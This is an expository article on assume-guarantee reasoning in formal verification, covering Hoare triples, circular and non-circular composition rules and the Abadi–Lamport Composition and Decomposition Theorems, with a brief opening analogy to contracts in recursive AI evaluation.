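# Assume-guarantee reasoning and contracts for composing component-level checks

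## Checking a component under an assumption

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for verifying systems made of several interacting parts. It belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that a program, protocol or circuit does what its designers intend. A verifier examines each part alone, writes down what that part assumes about its neighbours, and then shows that the neighbours behave that way. If these checks succeed, the verifier can draw a conclusion about the whole system without examining it as a whole. Computer scientists have developed the method since the early 1980s, and *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) describes it as a central tool of model checking, the automated search through all the states a system can reach.

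The method was developed for machines, but a large judgement has parts too. Recursive AI evaluation splits one judgement about an AI system, or about something it has produced, into subtasks that people and models carry out separately and may split again. Suppose a company wants to know whether a coding agent's change to a payment system is safe to release. One reviewer checks the code that reads user input, another checks who can see which records, and a model checks the outside libraries. The second reviewer delegates half of the work to two further models. These subtasks form an evaluation tree, with the original question at the top and answers passing upwards. The first reviewer probably assumes that somebody else has confirmed the list of changed files. If nobody has, the verdict can still be wrong even when every reviewer does faultless work. A subtask contract would record, for each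 node, what its evaluator assumes and what the answer establishes if those assumptions hold. How far such contracts can be trusted depends on conditions that verification researchers worked out for components much simpler than a person or a language model.

### State explosion

A component's state at a given moment consists of the values of its variables and the point it has reached in its program. Ten components with 100 possible states each have 10 × 100 = 1,000 states when counted separately. A state of the whole system combines one state from each component, so there can be up to 100^10 = 10^20 joint states. A computer that examined a billion of them every second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. An eleventh component would add only 100 states to the separate count but would multiply the maximum number of joint states by 100.

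Verification researchers call this growth "state explosion." Namjoshi and Trefler call it the main limitation on model checking in practice in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010). They note that for many useful specification languages, the work grows only in proportion to the number of states, so the problem is how many states there are.

The figure of 10^20 is an upper bound, since a real system seldom reaches every combination. Some methods also avoid listing states one by one. In *Symbolic Model Checking*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) represented whole sets of states as compact diagrams of logical formulas and checked models with more than 10^20 states. Their method exploits the repetitive structure that systems with many components often have, which a plain table of states cannot use. They warned that the diagrams do not prevent an explosion in all cases.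 Better data structures therefore make it possible to check larger systems, but a few more components can use up the gain.

Checking components separately avoids the multiplication, but few components behave well in every setting. In *Composing Specifications* (1993), Abadi and Lamport note that a Pascal program may do anything if it reads an input value of the wrong type, and so may a circuit if its input line carries a voltage between the levels for 0 and 1. A verifier who checks such a component against all possible inputs will find failures that could never occur in the finished system. To get a useful answer, the verifier has to describe the inputs the component will actually receive.

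### The vocabulary, on a small protocol

A database protocol illustrates each term. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) uses a toy version of two-phase commit, in which several databases must all accept a transaction or all drop it. Each database has a resource manager, which starts out working on the transaction and reports when it is prepared to commit. A single transaction manager collects these reports and orders a commit once every resource manager is prepared. Otherwise, it may order an abort. A resource manager that is still working may also abort on its own. The designers want the protocol to be consistent, which means that no resource manager has ever committed while another has aborted.

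A component is a part of the system that a verifier checks separately. Here the transaction manager is one component and the group of resource managers is the other. A component's environment is everything it interacts with, including other components, so the transaction manager is part of the resource managers' environment.

On their own, the resource managers can violate consistency, because nothing in their code stops one from obeying a commit order while another obeys an abort order. Checking them therefore requires an assumption, which is a condition that a component's check takes for granted about the environment. It is enough to assume that no commit order arrives before every resource manager has reported that it is prepared, and that commit orders and abort orders never both occur. A guarantee is the property that the component satisfies under the assumption, in this case consistency.

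The assumption suffices. If some resource manager has committed, a commit order must have arrived, so all of them had reported by then. A resource manager that has reported is no longer working, so it can no longer abort on its own, and the assumption rules out its receiving an abort order. This argument holds for any number of resource managers.

The remaining step is to discharge the assumption by showing that the other components' guarantees, or the outside environment, make it true. The transaction manager records which resource managers have reported and orders a commit only when all of them have. Once it has ordered a commit or an abort, its own state prevents it from ordering the other. This holds whatever the resource managers do, so the transaction manager's guarantee needs no assumption about them. An assumption paired with a guarantee is called a contract, and later researchers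 developed an algebra of contracts, with operations for refining and combining them.

The two basic kinds of guarantee are safety properties and liveness properties. A system that breaks a safety property does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the failure. For example, a component breaks "never sends a 1" the moment it sends a 1. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, as in "every request eventually gets an answer". No finite part of a run can break this property, because the answer may still come. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property. "Every request gets an answer within five seconds" is broken as soon as a request has waited more than five seconds.

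According to Abadi and Lamport, every run that violates a safety property has a finite beginning that already violates it, whereas every finite beginning of a run can continue in a way that satisfies a given liveness property. They add that any property is the conjunction of one safety property and one liveness property. Because a safety violation has a first moment of failure, one can also ask whether the system or its environment took the step that caused it. A liveness violation has no such step. Safety alone is a weak requirement, since a protocol in which nobody ever commits or aborts is consistent. Designers add liveness properties to rule out systems that are safe because they do nothing.

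Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, call a rule for inferring system properties from component checks sound if its conclusion holds whenever its premises hold. They call it complete if, whenever the conclusion is true, suitable assumptions exist that make the premises hold. The rule "if every component passes its own check under some assumption, the system is correct" is unsound because it does not require the assumptions to be discharged. It can therefore declare an incorrect system correct, so its results cannot be relied on. The very cautious rule "if some component has the property with no assumption at all, the system has it" is sound but incomplete. The toy protocol is consistent, but neither component can ensure consistency alone, so this rule cannot prove it.

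### The triple

The standard notation for a check under an assumption is the triple {f} M {g}, where M is a component, f an assumption and g a guarantee. The triple means that every run of M that satisfies f also satisfies g.

A run is one complete history of the system, an endless sequence of states that covers the neighbours' visible variables as well as M's own. Write L(M) for the set of all runs that M permits. Namjoshi and Trefler then define the triple by a single implication, which must hold for every run:

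f and L(M) together imply g.

A counterexample is therefore a single run that M permits in which f is true and g is false, so runs in which f fails never count against M. A stronger assumption leaves fewer runs to check. At the extreme, the triple {false} M {g} holds for every component and every guarantee, because no run satisfies "false". A proved triple is only as useful as the justification for its assumption. For example, the resource managers would easily pass a check that assumed no orders ever arrived, but the result would be useless in any real database.

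The definition also limits what a guarantee can express, because it applies to each run separately. Abadi and Lamport give the example of response times. A specification can require that the average response take less than a millisecond in every run with at least 10,000 requests, but not that the average over all possible runs stay below a millisecond, because no single run could satisfy or violate that requirement by itself.

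The notation descends from Tony Hoare's work on sequential programs, which do one thing after another and then stop. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) set out axioms and inference rules for proving properties of programs. In what later became the usual notation, {P} S {Q} means that if the precondition P is true when program S starts, and S finishes, then the postcondition Q is true at the end. For instance, {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1} holds, and so does {x ≥ 1} y := 10/x {y ≤ 10}. Since the first postcondition is the second precondition, a verifier can join the two programs and conclude that y ≤ 10 at the end whenever x ≥ 0 at the start.

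Hoare's triple is a restricted form of assumption and guarantee. Abadi and Lamport read the precondition as an assumption that the environment starts the program only when P is true, and the postcondition as a guarantee that the program finishes only when Q is true. This assumption covers only the start of the run, but a component that keeps exchanging signals with its neighbours also depends on what they do later. For example, if writing to a shared register takes several steps, a component that reads it in the middle of a write may get a meaningless value, even one of the wrong type. The component needs its environment to follow a protocol for as long as both are running, which no condition on the starting state can express. The assume-guarantee triple can express this requirement because f and g describe whole runs.

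### An assumption does not bind the environment

An assumption limits what a component's designer promises. Abadi and Lamport warn against reading it as a rule that the neighbours must obey, using the example of a keyboard. If the designer assumes that the user never presses two keys at once, the system guarantees proper behaviour only as long as the user presses one key at a time. A specification that required the user to press one key at a time would be impossible to implement, unless the system could control what the user pressed.

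They make the distinction precise by treating a run as a game. The environment chooses the initial state and moves first, and then the two sides alternate. On each turn, the environment may add any finite number of steps, and the system may add one step or none. The system wins if the resulting run satisfies the specification. A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins however the environment plays. Suppose the environment is supposed to decrease some variable x. If the specification requires that x decreases, the environment can win by leaving x unchanged, so no system implements the specification. A sensible specification allows every run in which the environment fails to decrease x, and constrains the system only in the other runs.

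Checking a component under an assumption does not show that the assumption is true. Either another component's guarantee discharges it, or it remains a condition on the outside world in the final result. The toy protocol has one such condition, a perfect network, which Dardik and Kang assume for simplicity. The original two-phase commit allows for messages that arrive late, out of order or not at all. A proof about the toy version is therefore no evidence about a database on an unreliable network, however carefully both components were checked.

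### Joining two checks

The simplest way to combine triples is the non-circular rule, which handles components in a fixed order. Write M1 ∥ M2 for the system in which M1 and M2 run together. The rule reads:

From {f} M1 {h} and {h} M2 {g}, infer {f} M1 ∥ M2 {g}.

The property h in the middle is M1's guarantee and M2's assumption. It need not appear in the statement to be proved, so it is an auxiliary assertion, a property introduced in a proof to describe an interface.

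The proof uses the fact that, in the model that Namjoshi and Trefler use, a run of M1 ∥ M2 is exactly a run that both M1 and M2 permit. Any run of M1 ∥ M2 that satisfies f is therefore a run of M1, so by the first premise it satisfies h. It is also a run of M2, and it satisfies h, so by the second premise it satisfies g. Repeating this step extends the rule to a chain of any length, in which each component's guarantee is the next one's assumption.

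The argument does not depend on whether f, g and h are safety or liveness properties, so the rule is sound for both. It does require the composed system to have at least one run. If M1 always sets a shared variable to 1 in the next step while M2 requires it to stay 0, no run satisfies both, and a system without runs satisfies every guarantee, including contradictory ones. Namjoshi and Trefler exclude such compositions from their theory, and a verifier who applies the rule must do the same.

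A numerical example shows what choosing h involves. At every step of a pipeline, M1 reads a whole number x and outputs y = 3x + 2, and M2 reads y and outputs z = 100 − 2y. The environment satisfies f, "x always lies between 0 and 10", and the system must satisfy g, "z is always at least 30".

Let h be "y is never more than 35". The first triple holds because the largest possible y is 32 when x is at most 10. The second triple also holds, because y = 35 gives z = 30 and a smaller y gives a larger z. By the rule, the pipeline keeps z at 30 or above whenever x stays in its range.

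Other choices of h fail in instructive ways.

| Auxiliary assertion h | {f} M1 {h} | {h} M2 {g} |
|---|---|---|
| y is never more than 20 | fails: x = 10 gives y = 32 | holds |
| y is never more than 32 | holds | holds |
| y is never more than 35 | holds | holds |
| y is never more than 40 | holds | fails: y = 40 gives z = 20 |

The proof works with any bound on y from 32, the smallest that M1 can guarantee, to 35, the largest under which M2 still works. With a bound of 20 or 40, the proof fails even though the pipeline works. A failed premise may therefore mean only that the verifier chose a poor h.

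The slack between 32 and 35 lets an engineer make some changes to M1 without rechecking M2. Suppose the engineer replaces M1 with a version that outputs 3x + 5. Its largest output is 35, so it still satisfies the first triple with h set at 35. If the verifier had chosen 32, the new version would fail and the proof would need a new h.

If the environment breaks the assumption by sending x = 12, then y = 38 and z = 24, which is too low. Both triples remain true because they cover only runs in which their assumptions hold. If the environment sends x = 11 instead, then z = 30, which is acceptable, although no proof guarantees it.

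The toy database protocol fits the same rule. M1 is the transaction manager, M2 is the group of resource managers, h is the assumption about commit and abort orders, and f is "true". Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu state the rule for this case, where no assumption remains for the complete system, and report that it has proved quite useful for safety properties despite its simplicity.

Non-circular reasoning forces the verifier to treat the system as a pipeline, even when the components send messages back and forth. Namjoshi and Trefler note that this can be counterintuitive when two components reach a joint result through a series of exchanges. Engineers designing a handshake tend to think of each side as relying on the other. To match that way of thinking, researchers devised circular rules, in which components' guarantees discharge one another's assumptions.

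### What completeness does and does not promise

The non-circular rule is complete as well as sound, but its completeness is only a weak recommendation because the proof takes one line. Suppose {f} M1 ∥ M2 {g} is true, and let h be "f holds, and the run is one that M1 permits", so that h describes everything M1 does.

The first premise, {f} M1 {h}, is then true by definition, because h describes exactly the runs of M1 that satisfy f. The second premise, {h} M2 {g}, requires that every run permitted by both M1 and M2 that satisfies f also satisfies g, which is the original question about the whole system. So a suitable h always exists, but this one makes the check no easier. Namjoshi and Trefler call the rule "in some sense, trivially complete" and say that its ready use in practice remains to be shown.

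An assumption can be modeled as a small state machine that tracks whether the environment is still behaving as expected. Checking a component under an assumption means exploring the states of both together, so a component with 100 states and an assumption with 5 give at most 500 combinations. For the ten components from earlier, that makes at most 5,000, compared with 1,000 states for the components alone. This is still a trivial number, though tracking the guarantee adds to it. But if one component's assumption describes everything the other nine do, the assumption alone may have 100^9 = 10^18 states, and checking the component against it can mean exploring all 10^20 combinations of the full system.

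Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu conclude that, in practice, an assumption should be much smaller than the component it stands for but restrictive enough for the neighbour's check to succeed. They describe finding such assumptions by hand as highly non-trivial. In the numerical pipeline, "y is never more than 35" works well because it replaces a formula for y with one bound and leaves out how y depends on x, which isn't needed to check M2. If two components share many details of their internal state, there may be no such assumption.

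In *You Assume, We Guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani applied assume-guarantee reasoning to large verification problems and found that it offered no instant solutions and that success depended critically on constructing suitable abstractions. Completeness guarantees that a proof exists, but not that the proof takes less computation than checking the whole system, and reducing that computation was the reason for splitting the system up.

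### Origins

Hoare's triples applied to programs that run and then stop. During the 1970s computer scientists turned to programs that run side by side and may never stop, and in 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed describing them in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". They still lacked a way to specify one such program separately from the others.

In *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, Misra and Chandy (1981) specified processes that communicate only by sending messages. They gave each process a pair of assertions, modeled on pre- and postconditions. As Stark (1986) explains in *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties*, the pair consists of an assumption r and a guarantee s, both statements about the messages exchanged so far. The guarantee s must hold before any message has passed. After that, if r has held at every earlier point of an exchange, s must hold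 up to and including the present point, so the guarantee always extends one message further than the assumption.

Misra and Chandy's Theorem of Hierarchy combines such specifications. To prove a specification of the whole network, with assumption R0 and guarantee S0, a verifier shows that the components' guarantees together imply S0, and that those guarantees together with R0 imply all of the components' assumptions. The second condition allows circular dependencies, in which the guarantees of two neighbouring processes each help to discharge the other's assumption.

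In 1981 and 1983, Cliff Jones proposed a similar division for safety specifications of programs that share variables instead of sending messages. His rely condition records the interference that a program must tolerate from the others, and his guarantee condition limits the interference that it may cause them. Howard Barringer and Ruurd Kuiper extended the division to liveness in 1983, with specifications split into an environment part and a component part. Stark, who surveyed this work, observed that pre- and postconditions were an earlier form of the same idea.

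Pnueli published his own rule in the mid-1980s, and *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* credits him with formulating the method for model checking. That is fair for model checking, though Misra and Chandy had a working proof rule for message-passing networks several years earlier. Abadi and Lamport describe Pnueli's rule as more general than Misra and Chandy's. It covers liveness properties, but it requires the verifier to carry out an explicit induction, a step-by-step proof whose starting point doesn't depend on any other component.

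## When components may rely on each other's guarantees

In Misra and Chandy's networks, two processes may each supply what the other assumes. In 1993 Abadi and Lamport asked when such circular reasoning is valid for any system whose runs are sequences of states, such as a program or a circuit. They started from an informal rule, the Composition Principle.

Suppose a system consists of components M1, …, Mn. Component Mi has an assumption Ai and a guarantee Gi, and the whole system should provide a guarantee G under an assumption A about the outside world. The principle has three conditions:

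1. If every component provides its guarantee, the system provides G.
2. If the outside world satisfies A and every component provides its guarantee, then every assumption Ai is true.
3. Each component Mi provides Gi under the assumption Ai.

If all three hold, the system provides G under A.

Each condition is reasonable on its own, but using them together makes the verifier's argument circular. The verifier needs the guarantees to show that the assumptions are true, and needs the assumptions to show that the components provide the guarantees, so it has no established fact to start from.

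The circularity is sometimes harmless. Hoare's rule for running one program after another is an instance of the principle, and it is sound because the first program finishes before the second starts, so the first program's postcondition is already true when the second relies on it. Components that run side by side have no such order.

### A rule that proves anything

For two components and no assumption about the outside world, the principle shrinks to this circular rule:

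From {G2} M1 {G1} and {G1} M2 {G2}, infer that every run of M1 ∥ M2 satisfies both G1 and G2.

Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* gives the smallest counterexample. Components M1 and M2 permit every run, and G1 and G2 are the same property G, which is true of some runs and false of others. For example, G could be "the lamp is always green", where neither component affects the lamp. Both premises then require that every run satisfying G satisfies G, which is trivially true. The conclusion is that the lamp is always green in every run, which is false.

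The same argument lets the unrestricted rule prove any property of any two components, so the rule is unsound. Maier notes that researchers have found many side conditions that make the rule sound, and that they usually prove soundness by induction.

The second condition of the Composition Principle lets a verifier use a component's own guarantee to discharge that component's own assumption. Abadi and Lamport considered forbidding this and found that doing so does not remove the problem. The lamp example already obeys the ban, since M1's assumption comes only from M2's guarantee and vice versa. Requiring safety properties is not enough either, because "the lamp is always green" is a safety property.

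In the lamp example, no component is in charge of the lamp. Abadi and Plotkin's *A Logical View of Composition* gives a contrasting case with two processes, M1 and M2, and two whole-number variables, x1 and x2. Only M1 writes x1 and only M2 writes x2. M1 guarantees that x1 never decreases (G1), assuming that x2 never does. M2 guarantees that x2 never decreases (G2), assuming that x1 never does. Here the circular conclusion that neither variable ever decreases is correct. This reasoning requires each guarantee to constrain only its own component, so that only a step of M1 can break G1 and only a step of M2 can break G2. The same property therefore cannot serve as the guarantee of two separate components unless no step can break it.

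### Two processes that copy each other

Whether the circular argument works also depends on the kind of property. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows this with two small processes. Process C owns c and repeats c := d forever. Process D owns d and repeats d := c forever. Each can read the other's variable but cannot write it, and both variables start at 0.

Let C's guarantee be "c always equals 0" and D's be "d always equals 0". Each process assumes the other's guarantee. C passes its check because c starts at 0 and, if d is always 0, C only copies zeros. D passes by the same reasoning. The circular reasoning leads to the conclusion that both variables are always 0, which is true.

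Now suppose the guarantees are "c eventually equals 1" and "d eventually equals 1". If d becomes 1 and stays there long enough for C to copy it, then c also becomes 1, so C passes its check. D passes by the same reasoning. But the processes have not changed, so when they run together, both variables stay at 0 forever.

| | "always 0" | "eventually 1" |
|---|---|---|
| C alone, assuming the same of d | holds | holds |
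| D alone, assuming the same of c | holds | holds |
| C and D together | holds | fails |

Any two processes that meet the "always 0" specifications keep both variables at 0, whatever their code, as long as they take turns and neither breaks its guarantee before its assumption fails. With the "eventually 1" specifications, some pairs bring both variables to 1 and others don't. If D set d to 1 without looking at c, then C would copy the 1 and both guarantees would hold. But D would then meet its guarantee without any assumption, so the non-circular rule would be enough. The mutual specifications alone don't rule out a pair in which each process waits for the other.

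### The first violation

Suppose, for contradiction, that C and D run together and that in some run one of the variables does not stay at 0. The argument against this has five premises:

1. The failure has a first moment. Some state is the earliest one in which c or d differs from 0.
2. This is not the initial state, because both variables start at 0.
3. A single process took the step into this state. Only C changes c, only D changes d, and they never do so in the same step. Say it was C, so that c changed and d stayed at 0.
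4. C's assumption had not failed by then, because d had been 0 in every state so far.
5. C does not break its guarantee before its assumption has failed.

The last premise rules out C having taken the step. The same argument with the names exchanged rules out D, so there is no such run.

Abadi and Plotkin prove the general case by induction on the length of a run. In their model the guarantees do not constrain the initial state, so a run with no steps satisfies all of them. For a longer run, the induction hypothesis is that every guarantee held before the last step. If another component or the outside world took that step, Gi still holds, because only Mi's steps can break it. If Mi took the step, Mi's assumption still holds, because a component's own steps cannot break its assumption, and Mi's specification then requires Gi to hold. Both cases depend on separate ownership, so the proof does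 not work for the lamp.

The argument fails for "eventually 1" because there may be no first moment at which a guarantee is violated. A run in which c and d stay at 0 forever violates both guarantees, but it is never too late for either variable to become 1. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission". Premises 3 and 4 therefore have no step to apply to. The run also satisfies both specifications. C's assumption is false in this run, so C satisfies its specification without ever setting c to 1, and the same holds for D.

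### One step longer

The fifth premise requires more than the triple {f} M {g} provides, because the triple concerns only complete runs. If d ever becomes 1, the assumption "d always equals 0" is false of the whole run, so the triple permits C to have set c to 1 long before. *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, by Jonsson and Tsay, presents the simplest form of the problem. One component satisfies "A implies G", the other satisfies "G implies A", and a verifier can discharge neither assumption, because both implications are true when A and G are both false.

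The repair generalises Misra and Chandy's idea that the guarantee should reach one message further than the assumption. Abadi and Lamport count states instead of messages and replace "A implies G" with "G holds at least one step longer than A". Write this as A ▷ G. A run satisfies A ▷ G if two things are true:

- if the whole run satisfies A, it also satisfies G;
- for every n ≥ 0, if A holds for the first n states, then G holds for the first n + 1 states.

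A property holds for the first n states if those states have some continuation that satisfies it. By convention, every property holds for the first zero states. The case n = 0 therefore requires G to hold for the first state, whatever the environment does.

There is also an intermediate version, "G holds at least as long as A", which requires only that G hold for the first n states whenever A does. The differences show up in C's specification, where A is "d always equals 0" and G is "c always equals 0":

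| First state with c ≠ 0 | First state with d ≠ 0 | A implies G | G at least as long as A | G one step longer than A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 3rd | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| 3rd | 3rd | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| 3rd | 5th | satisfied | violated | violated |
| 3rd | never | violated | violated | violated |

With the new form, a short induction justifies circular reasoning about safety properties. Suppose a run satisfies both A ▷ G and G ▷ A. Then both properties hold in the first state. If both hold for the first n states, A ▷ G implies that G holds through state n + 1, and G ▷ A implies the same for A. By induction, both hold for every finite beginning of the run. Because they are safety properties, they also hold for the whole run.

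This also resolves Maier's counterexample. If G is a safety property, then G ▷ G requires G to hold in the first state and, as long as it has held so far, to hold in the next state too, which is equivalent to G. A component that constrains nothing does not satisfy G ▷ G, so the rule's premises are false and we cannot use it to conclude anything about the lamp.

### Why the stronger form excludes no implementations

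A ▷ G is stronger than "A implies G" because it forbids runs in which the guarantee fails before the assumption does, but it allows the same implementations as long as they don't control their environment. Abadi and Lamport point out that such a system could exploit the forbidden runs only by predicting that its environment would break the assumption, which it cannot do.

In the game between system and environment, suppose C sets c to 1 while d is still 0. This run can satisfy "A implies G" only if d changes later. The environment can leave d at 0 forever, in which case the run satisfies A but violates G, and C loses. A strategy that wins against every environment never breaks its guarantee first, so it also satisfies the stronger specification. Abadi and Lamport proved a result of this kind in 1993 for safety properties where the assumption constrains only the environment's steps and the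 guarantee only the system's. Given a suitable initial state, the runs that a winning system can produce under "A implies G" are then exactly those in which G holds at least as long as A. If no single step can break both properties, "at least as long" and "one step longer" are equivalent.

Specifications are easier to combine in the form A ▷ G than as plain implications. The 1993 theorem used plain implication, so it had to refer to the winnable part of each specification, meaning the runs that a correct implementation could produce. According to the 1993 paper, writing this part as an explicit formula is likely to be very difficult. The form A ▷ G already excludes the runs that cause trouble, so a verifier can work from the specifications alone.

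### Components that react without delay

The prediction argument relies on a component responding after its environment has moved. Some hardware models have no such delay. An idealised wire or logic gate changes its output at the same instant as its input.

We can replace process C with a wire that keeps c equal to d at every instant, and process D with a wire that keeps d equal to c at every instant. The first wire satisfies "if d is always 0, then c is always 0". It even keeps c at 0 for at least as long as d stays at 0. But it does not keep c at 0 for one step longer, because when d becomes 1 in the third state, c does too, as in the second row of the table. So here the extra step correctly excludes an implementation.

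Together, the two wires require only that c = d. Both variables can therefore be 1 from the start, or start at 0 and later change to 1 at the same instant. Neither has to stay at 0, even though each wire passes its own check under plain implication. The first-violation argument fails here because it attributes the first wrong step to one component, but both guarantees are violated at the same instant.

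A delay in one component is enough to restore the conclusion. Suppose c starts at 0 and then always takes the value d had in the previous state, while d still equals c in every state. Then c is 0 in the first state, so d is too, so c is 0 in the second state, and so on. The delayed component's guarantee must hold for one step longer than its assumption, while the other component's guarantee only has to hold as long as its assumption does.

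Simultaneous steps also cause problems in less artificial systems. Abadi and Lamport connect two queues in series, each able to hold N values. The channel between them can hold one more, so from outside the pair should behave like one queue for 2N + 1 values. They specify the large queue so that only one component's outputs can change in any step, and the two small specifications don't imply that the pair meets this specification. The final output doesn't appear in the first queue's specification, and the original input doesn't appear in the second's, so the first queue can accept a value at the same instant as the second sends one, which the large queue's specification forbids.

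The first queue may pass on a value at the same instant as the outside receiver acknowledges one. Although the outside environment has behaved correctly, this breaks the second queue's assumption about its environment and leaves that queue's next output unconstrained. The proof can be completed by adding an explicit condition that the outputs of different components never change in the same step. Another way to prove the claim is to describe all the queues in a style that permits simultaneous changes.

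### The Composition Theorem

The 1995 theorem covers any number of components and an outside world. It needs two further pieces of notation.

The safety part of a property G, written safe(G), is the strongest safety property that G implies. A run satisfies safe(G) if every finite beginning of the run can be extended to a run that satisfies G. For example, "c always equals 0" is its own safety part. The safety part of "c eventually equals 1" is "true", because any finite beginning can be continued with a 1.

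A run satisfies A⁺ if it satisfies A, or if, for some n, A holds for its first n states and the relevant variables never change from state n + 1 onwards. State n + 1 may break A, so A⁺ permits one step that violates A as long as the relevant variables don't change after it.

The Composition Theorem has these hypotheses:

1. For every component i, safe(A) and safe(G1), …, safe(Gn) together imply Ai.
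2. (a) safe(A)⁺ and safe(G1), …, safe(Gn) together imply safe(G).
   (b) A and G1, …, Gn together imply G.

The conclusion is that A1 ▷ G1, …, An ▷ Gn together imply A ▷ G.

Hypothesis 1 discharges the components' assumptions. It matches the second condition of the Composition Principle, except that it uses only the safety parts of the guarantees. A component's own guarantee may still help discharge its own assumption. Hypothesis 2b matches the principle's first condition, that the components' guarantees together imply the system's guarantee.

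Hypothesis 2a has no counterpart in the informal principle. The system's guarantee must hold for one step longer than the assumption about the outside world, just as each component's guarantee holds for one step longer than that component's assumption. The verifier therefore has to show that the first outside step to violate the assumption does not immediately break G. Freezing the variables after that step turns this requirement into an ordinary statement about whole runs.

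The proof deals with safety first. Suppose the outside world satisfies A for the first n states. All the components' guarantees hold in the first state. As long as the guarantees and A have held so far, hypothesis 1 ensures that the components' assumptions have too, so each component keeps its guarantee for one more state. The guarantees therefore hold through state n + 1, and so does the safety part of G, by hypothesis 2a.

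The second step of the proof covers liveness. If A is true of the entire run, so are the safety parts of all the guarantees, and by hypothesis 1 so is every assumption Ai. The verifier has therefore discharged every assumption using safety properties alone. Each component satisfies "Ai implies Gi" for complete runs, so it provides all of Gi, including any liveness property Gi contains. Hypothesis 2b then yields G.

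For the copying processes with "always 0", the safety parts of the two guarantees are the guarantees themselves, and they imply the two assumptions, as Hypothesis 1 requires. With "eventually 1", both safety parts are "true", so Hypothesis 1 would require d to eventually equal 1 in every possible run. This is false, so the theorem does not apply.

Each hypothesis is a claim that a complete system, consisting of the outside world and the components' guarantees, satisfies a given property. A verifier can therefore check all the hypotheses with the usual methods for systems that have no environment.

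### Safety assumptions, liveness guarantees

In practice, the components' assumptions have to be safety properties, because hypothesis 1 derives them from safety properties. The components' guarantees may include liveness. The assumption A about the outside world may too, but its liveness part can help only in hypothesis 2b. Jonsson and Tsay point out that one can write a specification A ▷ G with a liveness assumption, but the composition rule will not discharge that assumption.

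In 1993 Abadi and Lamport did not expect this restriction to cause much difficulty. A specification usually requires the system to respond once the environment has done something, and it seldom assumes that the environment will do it. A designer who does need such an assumption can move it into the guarantee. For example, C could assume nothing and guarantee "if d eventually equals 1, then c eventually equals 1". They proved that moving the liveness part of an assumption into the guarantee leaves the set of correct implementations unchanged, provided that an environment that has kept the safety part so far can always still satisfy the liveness part.

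Moving the assumption lets the Composition Theorem apply to the copying example, but the two guarantees imply only that c eventually equals 1 if and only if d does, which is also true if both stay at 0 forever. To prove that either variable becomes 1, a verifier needs a fact from outside this circular argument, such as that one process sets its variable to 1 regardless of what the other does.

A liveness condition in a guarantee can hide a safety restriction, so writing one takes some care. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a program that starts with x = 0 and may move to x = 1 or x = 2, where only x = 2 leads to x = 3. If the specification adds "x eventually equals 3", the program must never move to x = 1, even though its list of permitted steps includes that move. The safety part of the complete specification is therefore stricter than the list of permitted steps alone.

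To avoid this, they recommend stating liveness as fairness, for instance by requiring that a permitted step eventually occur if it remains possible forever. Suitable fairness conditions add no hidden restrictions, so a verifier can find the safety part of a guarantee just by deleting those conditions, at least when the specification has no internal variables.

### Refining a program one process at a time

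The Composition Theorem suits reusable components, whose designers must state their assumptions explicitly because they do not know where others will use the components. Often the verifier already has a complete system and wants to replace its parts with more detailed ones. Abadi and Lamport derive a Decomposition Theorem for this case and illustrate it with a program that computes the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers.

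The program has two variables, which start at a = 233,344 and b = 233,577,899, and two processes. Process 1 repeats "if a > b, replace a by a − b". Process 2 repeats "if b > a, replace b by b − a". Each process tests and subtracts in one indivisible step. Eventually both variables reach the greatest common divisor of the starting values, which is 1, and stay there.

An implementation might not be able to access both a and b in one step. In the refined program, process 1 first copies b into a private variable. It then compares a with the copy and, if a is larger, subtracts the copy from a. Process 2 does the same with a and b swapped. H1 and H2 are the original, high-level descriptions of the processes, and L1 and L2 are the refined, low-level ones. The proof must show that L1 and L2 together imply H1 and H2.

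L1 alone does not imply H1. Suppose a = 18 and b = 12, and process 1 copies the 12. If b then changes to 5 before the subtraction, process 1 sets a to 18 − 12 = 6, but H1 allows only 18 − 5 = 13. Process 1 therefore needs assumption A1, that b changes only when a < b and that no step changes both a and b. With A1, L1 implies H1. If a > b when process 1 makes its copy, b cannot change before the subtraction. If a ≤ b, the copy is at least as large as a, so process 1 subtracts nothing. Process 2 needs A2, which is A1 with a and b swapped.

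The verifier proves A1 from H2, the high-level description of process 2, in which the process changes b only when b > a and never changes a. A2 follows from H1 in the same way. The verifier never has to consider both private copies at once, which a proof about L1 and L2 together would require.

The reasoning is circular all the same. The refined process 2 behaves like H2 only if A2 is true, A2 depends on process 1 behaving like H1, and that depends on A1. For a system of n such processes, the Decomposition Theorem makes the argument sound with these hypotheses for every process i:

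1. safe(H1), …, safe(Hn) together imply Ai.
2. (a) safe(Ai)⁺ and safe(Li) together imply safe(Hi).
   (b) Ai and Li together imply Hi.

The conclusion is that L1, …, Ln together imply H1, …, Hn.

Hypothesis 2a requires the refined process to keep following its high-level description for at least one step after its assumption fails. Without this hypothesis, the rule would be unsound. If every Ai and every Hi were the property "false", hypotheses 1 and 2b would be trivially true, and the rule would show that any program implements a contradiction. Hypothesis 2a fails in this case because a run in which nothing ever changes satisfies both false⁺ and the safety part of Li, but no run satisfies "false". The unchanging run satisfies false⁺ because, by convention, even "false" holds for the first zero states, and it satisfies the safety part of Li because that part never forces a process to act.

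In the GCD program, hypothesis 2a takes little extra work to check. Only a step that changes b can break A1, process 1's assumption, and no step changes both a and b. A step that breaks A1 therefore cannot also be a wrong step by process 1, so the verifier can replace safe(A1)⁺ with A1.

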